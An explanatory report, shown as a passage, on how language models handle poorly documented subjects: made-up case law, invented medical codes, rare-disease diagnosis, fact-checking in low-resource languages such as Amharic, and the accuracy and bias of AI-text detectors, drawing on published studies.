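|---|---|---|
| Common in life | Type 2 diabetes | Routine rulings by trial courts |
| Rare in life | Progeria, a disease that makes children age early | A genetic disorder known from one or two case reports |

Only a few hundred people worldwide have progeria, but doctors have been writing about it since the nineteenth century. A trial judge may sign several routine orders a day that nobody outside the dispute reads. A language model should therefore answer questions about progeria better than questions about such an order.

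### Court rulings that few people discuss

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of invented answers about case law. The researchers questioned GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 about random samples of cases from the three levels of US federal courts: the district courts (where most cases begin), the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court. Some questions were simple, such as whether a case existed. Harder ones asked what the court had decided or how the case related to another as precedent.

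GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of the questions and Llama 2 on 88%. The models did worst on district court cases, and better on cases that were newer, better known or from more prominent jurisdictions. District court rulings are the most common kind, far outnumbering those of the Supreme Court, which hears fewer than a hundred cases a year. But journalists, textbook writers and later judges discuss few of them, which probably explains the models' poor results.

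This unevenness can mislead people even when nothing in the answer is made up. Dahl and colleagues warn that a model that is more accurate on California law than on Wyoming law may make the law seem more uniform than it is. A person representing themselves in Wyoming could receive California's rule with no hint that it doesn't apply.

Models can also make errors about famous cases. ChatGPT once attributed a dissent to Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the landmark same-sex marriage case, although she had joined the majority. In the experiments, models often accepted false assumptions in a question, and their confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right.

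All four models are now several generations old and answered from memory, so the 58% is not an estimate for a current legal research tool that searches a database of rulings. A tool that reads the ruling itself depends less on what other people wrote about it, so the gap between courts should shrink, as long as the database covers minor courts as fully as the Supreme Court.

### Medical codes for everyday findings

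Hospitals attach standard codes to diagnoses, findings and procedures so that computers can compare records. SNOMED CT, a large international vocabulary, gives each concept a long number. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), Born, Kambhatla and colleagues asked three models to supply these numbers for phrases in hospital discharge summaries. In one version of the task, the researchers had already marked the phrases.

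| Model | Expected code | Another real code | Code missing from the US edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 42% | 19% |

The team counted how often each concept occurred in 100,000 discharge summaries and compared this with how often the models gave a nonexistent code for it. The correlation was −0.04, so the models invented codes for rare concepts barely more often than for common ones. Some of the phrases with the most invented codes were abbreviations from routine blood counts, such as WBC (white blood cells) and MCV (the average size of red cells).

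Documentation may still make a difference. The count measures how common a concept is in hospital notes, and doctors routinely write "MCV" without its SNOMED number. A model needs text that contains both the term and the number, just as Kandpal and colleagues found that a document had to mention both the subject and the answer. Born and colleagues could not count such pairs because they did not have the models' training text. They found slightly more invented codes for more specific concepts, with a correlation of 0.09, and suggest that general codes appear more often in training data.

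The −0.04 correlation also leaves out real codes for the wrong concept, which were two to four times as common as invented ones. It measures how well a straight line fits the data, so it can miss a relationship when a few concepts are far more frequent than the rest. The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a rival coding system, and they used a commercial engine to label much of the test data. They acknowledge that this favours their own product in the accuracy scores. The finding about invented codes is less vulnerable to that bias because anyone can check whether a code exists.

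Letting the models choose from five codes found by a search almost eliminated invented codes. But even Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the three models with this method, recovered only about a quarter of the expected codes.

### Hard cases from a medical journal

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) tests MAI-DxO, a system that runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors, on cases that are rare but well described. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. According to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, Microsoft used 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians using textbooks and web searches, and 22% for those without them.

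On a second set, drawn from American emergency admissions, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%. The AI did about equally well on both sets, but the physicians did 11 points worse on the journal cases, probably because a generalist may never have treated a patient with the disease, while a model can draw on what specialists have written about it.

The comparison has limits. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, points out that specialists or teams usually handle such cases, and none took part. Much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. The models' training text may have included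 some of the journal cases, but the score on emergency cases was similar, so memorised articles are unlikely to explain the whole result.

### Diseases that few people have

*RareArena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected about 50,000 published cases of 4,597 rare diseases. GPT-4o, the best of the ten models tested, named the right disease first in 33.1% of cases before confirmatory tests, and in 64.2% of a smaller set with complete information. In this collection, accuracy was not lower for rarer diseases. According to *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the RareArena team instead linked accuracy to how often PubMed, the main index of medical articles, mentions a disease.

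Jiang and colleagues found a steep decline in their own test of 2,000 patient records, each listing findings such as seizures or short stature. "Ultra-rare" here means affecting fewer than one person in 100,000. The figures show how often each system ranked the right answer first.

| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
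| The team's profile-matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser, without genetic data | 21.2% | 13.3% |

The team's program and Exomiser, which are not language models, compare a patient's findings with profiles that experts have compiled. The team's program has one profile per disease, while Exomiser ranks genes. The team's program lost much less accuracy than the language models, so uninformative findings alone do not explain why the ultra-rare cases were hard.

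Part of the language models' decline in accuracy from less rare to ultra-rare diseases comes from a few famous diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1, a genetic condition that causes tumours on nerves, accounts for 35% of the less rare cases in the full collection. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases dropped from around 40% to around 10%, which was still two to six times their accuracy on ultra-rare ones.

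To separate prevalence from documentation, the team compared diseases that had the same number of patients in the collection. The gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases narrowed only slightly, from 15.9 to 15.1 percentage points. This is the best evidence that documentation isn't the whole explanation, but the number of patients is a crude measure of the amount of text. Twenty patients in a single article leave much less to learn from than twenty in separate articles. Matching individual diseases more closely gave a similar gap but produced only 13 pairs, and the researchers don't claim to have isolated an effect of prevalence.

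The accuracy of their profile-matching program can depend heavily on one document. The program initially ranked the correct disease first in 49.4% of ultra-rare cases. That fell to 25.6% when the team removed any finding from the correct disease's profile if its only source was the article about that same patient. For less rare diseases, accuracy fell only from 41.9% to 31.4%. A stricter check cut the ultra-rare figure to 5.2%, so the program's accuracy on new patients is very uncertain.

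A confidence threshold can't rescue a model that is nearly always wrong. If a model is right on a share *p* of cases and answers only the share *c* in which it is most confident, then

accuracy among answered cases ≤ min(1, *p*/*c*)

Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right on 4.3% of ultra-rare cases, or 43 in 1,000. If it answers only the 100 of those 1,000 cases where it is most confident, at most 43 answers can be right, even if its confidence scores rank every correct answer first. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right on 22.4%, or 224 in 1,000, so all 100 of its answers could be right, though its confidence scores may not rank correct answers first.

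### Published cases and hospital patients

Tests built from published cases may overstate how well a model handles patients in an ordinary hospital. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a review that pools earlier results, reports an average accuracy of 43.3%. Accuracy was 52.0% on one collection of cases, RareBench, and 21.7% on another, the Phenopacket Store, from which Jiang and colleagues took their patients. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) reports that open models did badly on rare diseases in real hospital notes, despite better earlier results on idealised cases.

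In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 360 teaching cases from a public radiology website and 360 unpublished cases from a Chinese hospital. When given only the patient's history, nine models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching cases, but seven scored lower on rare diseases in the hospital cases.

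One would expect this reversal if published write-ups, rather than the diseases themselves, had made the rare teaching cases easier. The hospital histories were in Chinese, but that doesn't explain the reversal, since translating them into English lowered every model's score. However, only 31 of the hospital cases involved rare diseases. When the models also saw images chosen by a radiologist, all four commercial models and one other did better on rare diseases in the hospital cases too.

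Language made little difference in another test. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* covers 4,917 cases in ten languages, including Czech, Japanese and Turkish. The researchers built the cases from standard medical terms and translated templates, which are tidier than a doctor's notes. None of the languages is low-resource, so the result doesn't extend to a clinic that keeps its records in Amharic.

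An individual patient can also be poorly documented, whatever the disease. In work by Jiang and colleagues, one of the strongest confidence signals was the gap between the program's first and second candidates. Among the 10% of ultra-rare cases with the widest gaps, the program was right 81% of the time. But none of the 217 sampled patients with only one or two recorded findings qualified as a confident case, compared with 24.6% of those with more than fifteen. The program was nearly as accurate for patients with one or two findings (19.4%) as for those with eight to eleven (24.0%). A clinic that relied on this signal would tend to miss people on their first visit, before anyone had examined them in detail.

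### Finding out which kind of rarity applies

A doctor can check separately how rare a disease is and how much has been written about it. Orphanet, a reference database of rare diseases, lists how common many of them are, and a PubMed search shows how many articles discuss the disease. The search should include the specific question, because hundreds of articles about a disease's genetics are little help with a question about treating it in pregnancy.

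If a rare disease has a large literature, a strong model's suggestions are useful, and the doctor can check them against the articles. If there are only a few articles, it is safer for the doctor to read those and also run a profile-matching tool. If a model doesn't list such a disease, that is weak evidence that the patient doesn't have it.

For a court ruling, a lawyer can look up how many later decisions and articles cite it. If hardly any do, little has been written about the ruling, however ordinary the dispute, and the lawyer should get the full decision from the court or a legal database. A neutral question, such as "How did each judge vote?", is safer than asking why a particular judge dissented.

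Codes and case citations need checking even when the subject is familiar, as the blood-count abbreviations showed. A SNOMED code ends in a check digit that software can calculate from the other digits, and most of the malformed codes in the test by Born and colleagues had the wrong check digit. A code with the right check digit can still be out of date or belong to another concept, so the coder also has to look it up in the current edition and read the description.

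## Fact-checking a claim in a low-resource language

Suppose a post in Amharic claims that the village councillor has cancelled the building of a new school. Fact-checking software would handle it in four steps: pick out the claim, look for an earlier fact-check of it, search for evidence, and propose a verdict. Each step depends on different reference data, and a mistake in an early step spoils the later ones. If the software fails to pick out the claim, for example, even the best verdict model can't assess it.

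Researchers usually test each fact-checking step separately, giving it the correct output of the previous step. A newsroom that runs all the steps in sequence should expect worse results than the scores for any single step.

### Spotting the claim

The post may also contain a greeting, an insult and a guess about the councillor's motives. A journalist could check only the sentence about the school. Software learns the difference from sentences that people have labelled as checkable or not, and most of those are in English.

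Developers who lack labelled Amharic sentences can take a model already trained on text in many languages, fine-tune it (train it further) on English examples of this one task, and hope that the skill carries over. Amatya and Setty (2026), in *Multilingual Fact-Checking at Scale*, describe a model of this kind that the fact-checking company Factiverse uses. It has 560 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot, and its training set contained 84,312 sentences. Amatya and Setty tested it in 114 languages by translating labelled English sentences with Google Translate.

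They scored the results with F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged sentences that really are checkable, with recall, the share of checkable sentences that the software flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If software flags 100 sentences, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 80 it should have flagged, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. Most studies of fact-checking report macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each category. A rare category therefore counts as much as a common one.

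Factiverse's model had a macro F1 of 0.90 in English and an average of 0.73 across all languages. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.69 in English and 0.75 on average, so it did no worse outside English. GPT-5.2's English score is unclear because the paper gives it as 0.85 in the text and 0.62 in a table, but its Nepali score of 0.42 is much lower than either figure.

These results come from a company testing its own product on machine-translated sentences, which are tidier than real posts. The model could make errors when an Amharic speaker mixes in English words or spells a name in an unusual way, and this test would not reveal them. For a newsroom with little money, one clear advantage of the small model is its cost, which Amatya and Setty put at $0.002 per 1,000 sentences, compared with $4.35 for Claude.

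When the software misses a claim, it moves on to the next post and keeps no record of the miss. Claims can also be lost when a language model replies in the wrong format. About 7% of GPT-5.2's replies and 11% of Claude's were something other than the "yes" or "no" that the prompt required, and software that looks only for "yes" would drop the sentences those replies were about. Finding out how many claims are missing requires an Amharic speaker to read a sample of the posts that the software passed over.

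### Matching the claim to earlier fact-checks

If a fact-checker has already investigated the claim, the newsroom can reuse that work. To find it, the software needs an archive of past fact-checks and a way to recognise the same claim in different words or another language. It usually uses an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then ranks the archived fact-checks by similarity to the post.

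*Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* tests two embedding models on 1,239 pairs of posts and matching fact-checks. The better model ranked a correct match first 38.8% of the time and placed one in the first 20 results 88.5% of the time. Software that accepts the first result will therefore usually be wrong, even when a person who read all 20 would find the match.

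Many of the wrong results came from a few popular topics. COVID-19 and vaccines were the subject of 23% of the posts but 49.5% of the claims retrieved for them, while politics was the subject of 22.4% of the posts but only 8.7% of the retrieved claims. The researchers call this retrieval bias, a tendency to return certain fact-checks more often than their relevance justifies. The most common top result, returned for 12 posts, was a fragment of web code rather than a claim. The researchers acknowledge that some of the skew may come from the archive itself, because fact-checkers wrote so much about the pandemic.

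A similarity search always ranks something first, even when the archive contains nothing relevant. For the post about the school, the top result could easily be a well-known fact-check about school closures during the pandemic. The similarity score would give little warning, because the scores of correct and incorrect top results largely overlapped. Asking Qwen3 8B, a small open model, whether each candidate was relevant raised the share of posts with a correct first match to 63.1%. The same check with Llama 3.1 8B brought no improvement.

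Matching a post to a fact-check is harder when the two are in different languages, and the relevant fact-check for an Amharic post will often be in English or Arabic. The same researchers gave six open models 16,000 pairs of posts and fact-checks in 20 languages and asked whether each pair matched. With English instructions, the average macro F1 was 0.67 when the post and the fact-check were in the same language and 0.61 when they were not. For same-language pairs, translating a bare question into that language lowered the average score by 0.04, but translating a prompt that also explained the task raised it by 0.02. A newsroom that writes its prompts in Amharic should therefore explain the task fully.

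### The supply of fact-checks

Matching can only find claims that somebody has already checked. A vaccine rumour that spread from English into Amharic may well be in the archive, but the claim about the school almost certainly isn't.

Fewer organisations are now adding to the archive. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 6% fewer active fact-checking projects in 2026 than at the peak two years earlier, though its count doesn't show how many fact-checks have been lost or in which languages. If a language has only one fact-checking organisation and it closes, nobody is left to publish new fact-checks in that language.

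Fact-checking organisations' output was already small. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate of about 110,000 fact-checks a year from more than 400 organisations, or around five a week per organisation. *M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) adds that English-speaking organisations are more numerous and publish more articles.

The decline affects training and testing as well as matching. Developers train verdict models on past fact-checks, and researchers score the models' verdicts against them. A language with few fact-checks therefore has a nearly empty archive, little training material, and no good way to measure how badly the software performs.

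### Finding the evidence

If nobody has already fact-checked the claim, the software has to look for documents such as a council notice or a local news report. Factiverse's system uses a language model to turn the claim into questions, sends these to several search engines and divides the results into passages. An embedding model keeps the passages closest to the claim. The system also favours outlets with good credibility ratings. This should keep out some propaganda, but it may also rank a small Amharic news site lower because nobody has rated it.

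*AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of this step in low-resource languages. It has more than 18,000 claims in English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Swahili, Twi and Wolof. About half are health claims, which annotators wrote in English from World Health Organization articles. Translators then translated the claims and the articles into the other languages, so comparisons on these claims are unusually fair because every language has the same ones. The other half, on culture and news, come from Wikipedia pages and news articles in each language, so they differ between languages.

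The researchers scored each search from 0 to 1, giving higher scores when relevant documents appeared nearer the top of the results. For health claims, when the documents were only in the claim's language, the best embedding model scored 0.63 in English, 0.43 in Amharic and an average of 0.42 across the African languages.

They then put the documents in all 11 languages into one collection, so each claim had 11 relevant documents, one per language. The same model's average score in the African languages fell to 0.11. It fell because the model failed to find the translations, not because the collection was larger. When the researchers counted only documents in the claim's own language, the score stayed at 0.42. A model adapted for African languages did better, but scored only 0.22. The first model's score on English claims also fell, from 0.63 to 0.23.

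A search in only one language can therefore miss relevant sources in another, such as the Amharic notice or an English report that would settle the claim. A newsroom can reduce this risk by translating the claim and searching separately in each language a source might use. For the school, these could include Oromo as well as Amharic and English.

The software also has to find the sentences that matter within a document. On the health claims, the model that scored highest in African languages averaged 0.41 across them and scored 0.74 in English. Bigger models did only slightly better. An embedding model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.37, compared with 0.34 for one with 0.6 billion from the same family.

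Part of this gap may come from how the researchers built the test. Annotators who wrote English claims while reading an English article probably reused some of its words. The translators may then have translated the same word differently in the claim and the article, which would make the sentences harder to match. A keyword search, which depends entirely on shared words, scored 0.78 in English and 0.38 in the African languages.

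The results for culture and news fit this explanation, since annotators wrote those claims directly in each language. On these claims, the same keyword search averaged 0.54 in the African languages and 0.75 in English, and it reached 0.80 in Shona. It also beat every embedding model on average in the African languages, so newsrooms have good reason to keep using this older method. In the search for whole documents, one embedding model scored higher in Amharic (0.56) than in English (0.43). But other models reached 0.75 in English, so the difference reflects that model's weak English score more than good Amharic search.

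A failed search may return nothing, which is easy to notice. It may instead return a report about a different village's school, or a page by the councillor's rival that fills a data void. The verdict model then receives a document that looks like evidence.

### Reaching a verdict

In the last step, a model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it unsettled. The model has to understand the language well, and small models also need labelled examples of the task.

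Several studies have found that models give worse verdicts on claims in languages with less text. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* reports this pattern in a test of five models, including GPT-4o, on 61,500 claims in 30 languages. A study from Hong Kong Baptist University, *Performance unfairness of large language models in cross-language fact-checking* (2026), found the same pattern with 4,500 claims in nine languages. It measured the inequality with statistics such as the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. Fine-tuning and more restrictive prompts both reduced the inequality, and fine-tuning reduced it more. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) used 5,000 claims to study a related problem, the mismatch between models' confidence in their verdicts and the accuracy of those verdicts.

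*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) reports one of the largest gaps. Shah gave two small models 190 claims in each of four languages. The evidence for each claim was its professional fact-check, with the sentences that revealed the verdict removed. In two further versions of the test, Shah translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English.

| Language of the claim | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
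|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 58% |
| German | 71% | 64% |
| Greek | 25% | 47% |
| Romanian | 18% | 34% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64% | 51% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 51% | 43% |

These results are weak evidence about current systems because both models date from 2024 and are tiny by today's standards. The drop from English to Romanian also varied between them, from 62 points for Llama to 24 for Qwen. Greek and Romanian have far more digital text than Amharic, so the test doesn't cover the languages with the least text.

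The scoring is a more serious problem. Shah counted only claims that fact-checkers had refuted, because the collection had no supported claims in these languages. A model that labeled every claim "refuted" would score 100%. Llama's 80% in English could mean that it assessed the evidence correctly, or that it tended to label English claims false. Differences between claims can't explain the gains from translation, because each comparison uses the same claims before and after, but a greater tendency to answer "refuted" in English could.

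Shah also changed important details in the most relevant sentences of the evidence. With 70% of those sentences altered, Llama's accuracy in English fell from 80% to 17%, about as low as its score in Romanian with the original evidence. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since the model was instructed to base its verdict on the evidence. Even so, a model's fluency in English does not protect it when the search step returns a misleading page. Readers would also get little warning from Llama's explanations, which another model rated at 19 out of 25 with the original evidence and 15.5 with the altered version.

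### Tests with little or no gap

Commercial models have done about equally well across languages in some tests. Geng and colleagues collected 6,980 claims about images, in ten languages including Arabic, Tamil, Telugu and Turkish, from 22 fact-checking organisations. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the multilingual claims about as well as the English ones, while some open models did much worse on the multilingual set. Some of the best scores were in Telugu, which has much less digital text than German or Spanish, but Telugu was among the weakest languages for the open models.

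Those two commercial models were small and cheap even when they were new, so level results don't necessarily require the strongest systems. However, fact-checkers publish few articles about true claims, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some, and a model might tell these from the false claims by their style. Most of the ten languages also have plenty of text. No model had an F1 above 0.80 in any version of the balanced test.

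Amatya and Setty compared verdicts in 28 languages, with 300 pairs of claims and evidence in each. The figures are macro F1 scores.

| System | English | Average of 28 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Factiverse's fine-tuned model | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8b | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The general-purpose models did almost as well in the other languages as in English, but not especially well in any of them. Factiverse's specialised model was much better in English but lost most of that lead in the other languages. GPT-5.2 and Claude beat it by a wide margin in Amharic, so a newsroom checking Amharic claims would be wrong to choose it for its English score.

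Comparisons between languages are difficult because each language usually has its own claims. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), an early test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, explains that some fact-checking organisations investigate only local issues, while others take on anything that goes viral. The claims in a low-resource language may therefore be easier or harder than the English ones for reasons unrelated to language.

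The health claims in *AfrIFact* avoid this problem. When Azime and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the right document, it judged 88% of the claims correctly in English, 87% in Amharic and 83% on average across the African languages. The lowest scores were in Twi (79%) and Wolof (77%), which also have the least digital text of the ten. The gap was much wider for the open model Gemma 3 27B, which scored 80% in English and 61% in the African languages.

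GPT-5.2's gap was wider on culture and news, where it scored 98% in English and 80% in the African languages. But its scores on these claims did not follow the amount of text in each language. It scored 92% in Twi and 71% in Swahili, even though one large web collection has nearly a hundred times as much text in Swahili as in Twi. Differences between the claims, or between the annotators who labelled them, probably explain part of the gap between Twi and Swahili.

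### Training a model for the language

Fine-tuning works well if there are enough labelled fact-checks. In *When Scale Meets Diversity*, Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues (2025) tested models on X-Fact, a collection of 31,189 claims in 25 languages with seven possible verdicts, from "true" to "complicated". A fine-tuned model with 270 million parameters reached a macro F1 of 0.58. The best of three language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters reached 0.17, even after some extra training.

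The small model's score fell to 0.43 on 12 languages missing from its training examples. It still scored far above the larger models, though these were mid-sized open models and not the strongest available. Part of its skill therefore carries over to a new language, but the best results require past fact-checks in that language, which Amharic largely lacks.

A few examples in the prompt can be more useful than a small training set. Azime and colleagues tested AfriqueQwen-14B, a model adapted for African languages, on the health claims. It first scored 34%, about what random guessing among three verdicts would give. Fine-tuning on their small training set raised the average in the African languages to 60%, while showing the original model three worked examples raised it to 77%. The researchers did not search for the best training settings, so fine-tuning could probably do better. With the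 same three examples, the model scored 92% in English, 15 points higher than in the African languages.

### Where the gap remains

The gap between languages has probably narrowed more in judging claims than in finding evidence. On identical health claims, GPT-5.2 was 6 points less accurate in African languages than in English, while the best document search scored about a third lower. But no study here tracked results on the same test over several years, so the narrowing is inferred from the smaller gaps in stronger models.

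The comparison also favours the verdict step, because Azime and colleagues used one of the leading language models for verdicts but mostly small open models for search. A leading model that could search repeatedly, in several languages, might find more of the evidence, but they did not test this.

A rough calculation shows that improving the search can help more than improving the verdict model. Suppose software finds the right document for 40 of 100 claims and judges 83% of those correctly, giving about 33 correct verdicts based on evidence. A perfect verdict model would raise that to 40. Finding the right document for 60 claims, with the original verdict model, would raise it to about 50.

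Neither improvement helps when the only record is on paper. For the claim about the school, the software should answer "not enough information", and a newsroom should check that it can. A test containing only false claims, like Shah's, would count that answer as an error, so the newsroom's test should also include some true claims and some that nobody can settle from documents online. To check the claim about the school, the newsroom should then telephone the council.

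## Testing whether a text was written by AI

If the council answers the newsroom with a written statement in Amharic and an editor suspects that a chatbot wrote it, the editor can paste it into an AI text detector. The result doesn't show whether the statement is true, since people write falsehoods and chatbots often write accurate prose. In English, the best detectors now wrongly flag very few human texts, but in languages with little text, some freely available detectors wrongly flag most of them.

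### How a detector decides

Some detectors are classifiers trained on texts labelled as human or AI-written. They learn whatever separates the two sets, which can include topic, length and punctuation as well as authorship.

Other detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text token by token and assigns a probability to each one, given the tokens before it. The average surprise is the text's entropy:

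H = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e<sup>H</sup> and ranks texts in the same order. Chatbots tend to pick probable words, so their texts usually have lower entropy than people's, and the detector flags anything below a cutoff. Later versions, such as Binoculars, compare the probabilities from two models. These methods need no AI-written examples, but someone still has to choose the cutoff, and that takes human writing.

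A test for AI writing has to be calibrated on human writing of the same kind as the text being tested. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, measured the entropy of Czech texts. Human texts from a collection of mostly news and magazines averaged 3.30, and GPT-4o's imitations of them averaged 2.14. A cutoff halfway between, at 2.72, would separate the two well. But thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, averaged 2.34, so the same cutoff would wrongly flag most of them as AI-written. A simple classifier trained on the same collection wrongly flagged 1% of new human texts from the collection and 80% of the abstracts.

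### Essays by non-native writers

The debate about fairness began with Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven widely used detectors on 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, from a Chinese educational forum, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

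Liang and colleagues blamed limited vocabulary, which makes a text more predictable. When they had ChatGPT reword the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker, the average rate at which detectors flagged them fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, their rate rose from 5% to 57%. Flagging the simplified essays was not entirely a mistake, since ChatGPT had altered them. But the detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often after an AI had rewritten them, which is strong evidence that they were responding to word choice more than to authorship.

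The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence. It rests on 179 essays, the writers differed in age and task as well as language, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy, as The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) reports.

### Replies and later tests

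Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, objected that the TOEFL essays were all shorter than 150 words and that Liang and colleagues had not tested its product. Adamson's *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners* describes the company's own test, which used up to 2,000 texts for each combination of writer group and length. Above 300 words, the detector's minimum, the gap between native and non-native writers was small and not statistically significant. Between 150 and 300 words, the gap was larger and false positives were well above the company's 1% target. Although this is a vendor's test of its own product, it includes an unfavorable result on short texts, which other researchers have also found difficult.

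The Czech study found no consistent bias. Non-native writers of Czech had higher entropy than native schoolchildren, 3.48 against 3.19, because their grammatical errors were hard for the model to predict and Czech's many word endings make such errors easy. Plagramme, a commercial detector, flagged 2% of the non-native essays and 1% of the native ones, a difference that could be chance. Al Ali and colleagues also ran Plagramme on the essays from 2023. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, so the English gap was smaller but had not disappeared. Its scores on those essays had almost no correlation with entropy, which suggests that predictability no longer explains the gap.

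*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 detectors on a much larger sample of 41,743 essays by American students, about a quarter of them English learners. Most detectors were more likely to flag learners, but the effect was both statistically significant and large enough to matter in only four. Seven flagged non-White learners significantly more often than other students, and only one did so for White learners. However, the sample had nearly eight times as many non-White learners, which makes a difference easier to detect. More accurate detectors tended to be less biased. The most accurate, from Desklib, had an AUROC of 0.994, and its average scores for learners and other students differed by only 0.001.

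The choice of detector can matter more than the writer's background. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native authors. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple predictability test. Corrections by native-speaking editors lowered the rate for one detector from 17% to 8% and raised it for another from 25% to 32%. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

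*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian, argues that formulaic writing conditions may account for some of the gap between groups, which is another reason to be cautious about group comparisons. An exam essay with a set structure could look machine-made whoever writes it, and language learners write a lot of exam essays.

### Current detectors in English

Commercial detectors have improved greatly since 2023. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three on 495 human passages from blogs, fiction and scientific writing, all written before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. Each detector missed at most 0.7% of ordinary AI text, but they missed much more when the AI imitated a particular author.

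Free detectors can be far less accurate than commercial ones. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, reports that an open-source detector flagged up to 78% of human texts as AI-written, while Pangram, a commercial tool, made almost no errors. The commercial tools still lost accuracy on passages of fewer than 50 words, according to an account of the same study by Chicago Booth, the university's business school.

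A detector that rarely flags human writing may still miss a lot of AI writing. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but classified between 26.5% and 45.2% of AI-rewritten ones as fully human, depending on the field. A "human" result is therefore weak evidence that nobody used AI.

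General-purpose chatbots can now also detect AI-written text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that the strongest commercial models match trained detectors and have false positive rates near zero. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified whether the author was a human or an AI 94% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

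### Low-resource languages

Almost all of this evidence is in English. Even *DetectRL-X* (2026), which has 3.46 million samples and describes itself as the largest known multilingual collection for this task, covers only eight languages.

*BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026) covers a much broader collection. Its summary gives 79 languages and over 202,000 samples, while its detailed description gives 78 languages and 201,279 samples. About 123,000 samples are human-written texts from fact-checking organisations, in 57 languages. Nineteen language models wrote, edited or translated the other 78,000 or so, in 71 languages. The researchers classed 20 languages as high-resource and 58 as low-resource, based on how much digital material exists in each.

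The headline drop of up to 25.3 points on low-resource languages comes from a single older model on a different task, sorting true and false texts into eight categories. When classifiers only had to decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text, the gap depended on the languages they were trained on. The table gives macro F1 scores for five of the nine classifiers.

| Classifier | High-resource, trained on other languages | Low-resource, trained on other languages | High-resource, trained on all languages | Low-resource, trained on all languages |
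|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.873 | 0.802 | 0.855 | 0.912 |
| mDeBERTa | 0.872 | 0.830 | 0.841 | 0.895 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.789 | 0.797 | 0.824 | 0.876 |
| XLM-100 | 0.798 | 0.674 | 0.774 | 0.797 |
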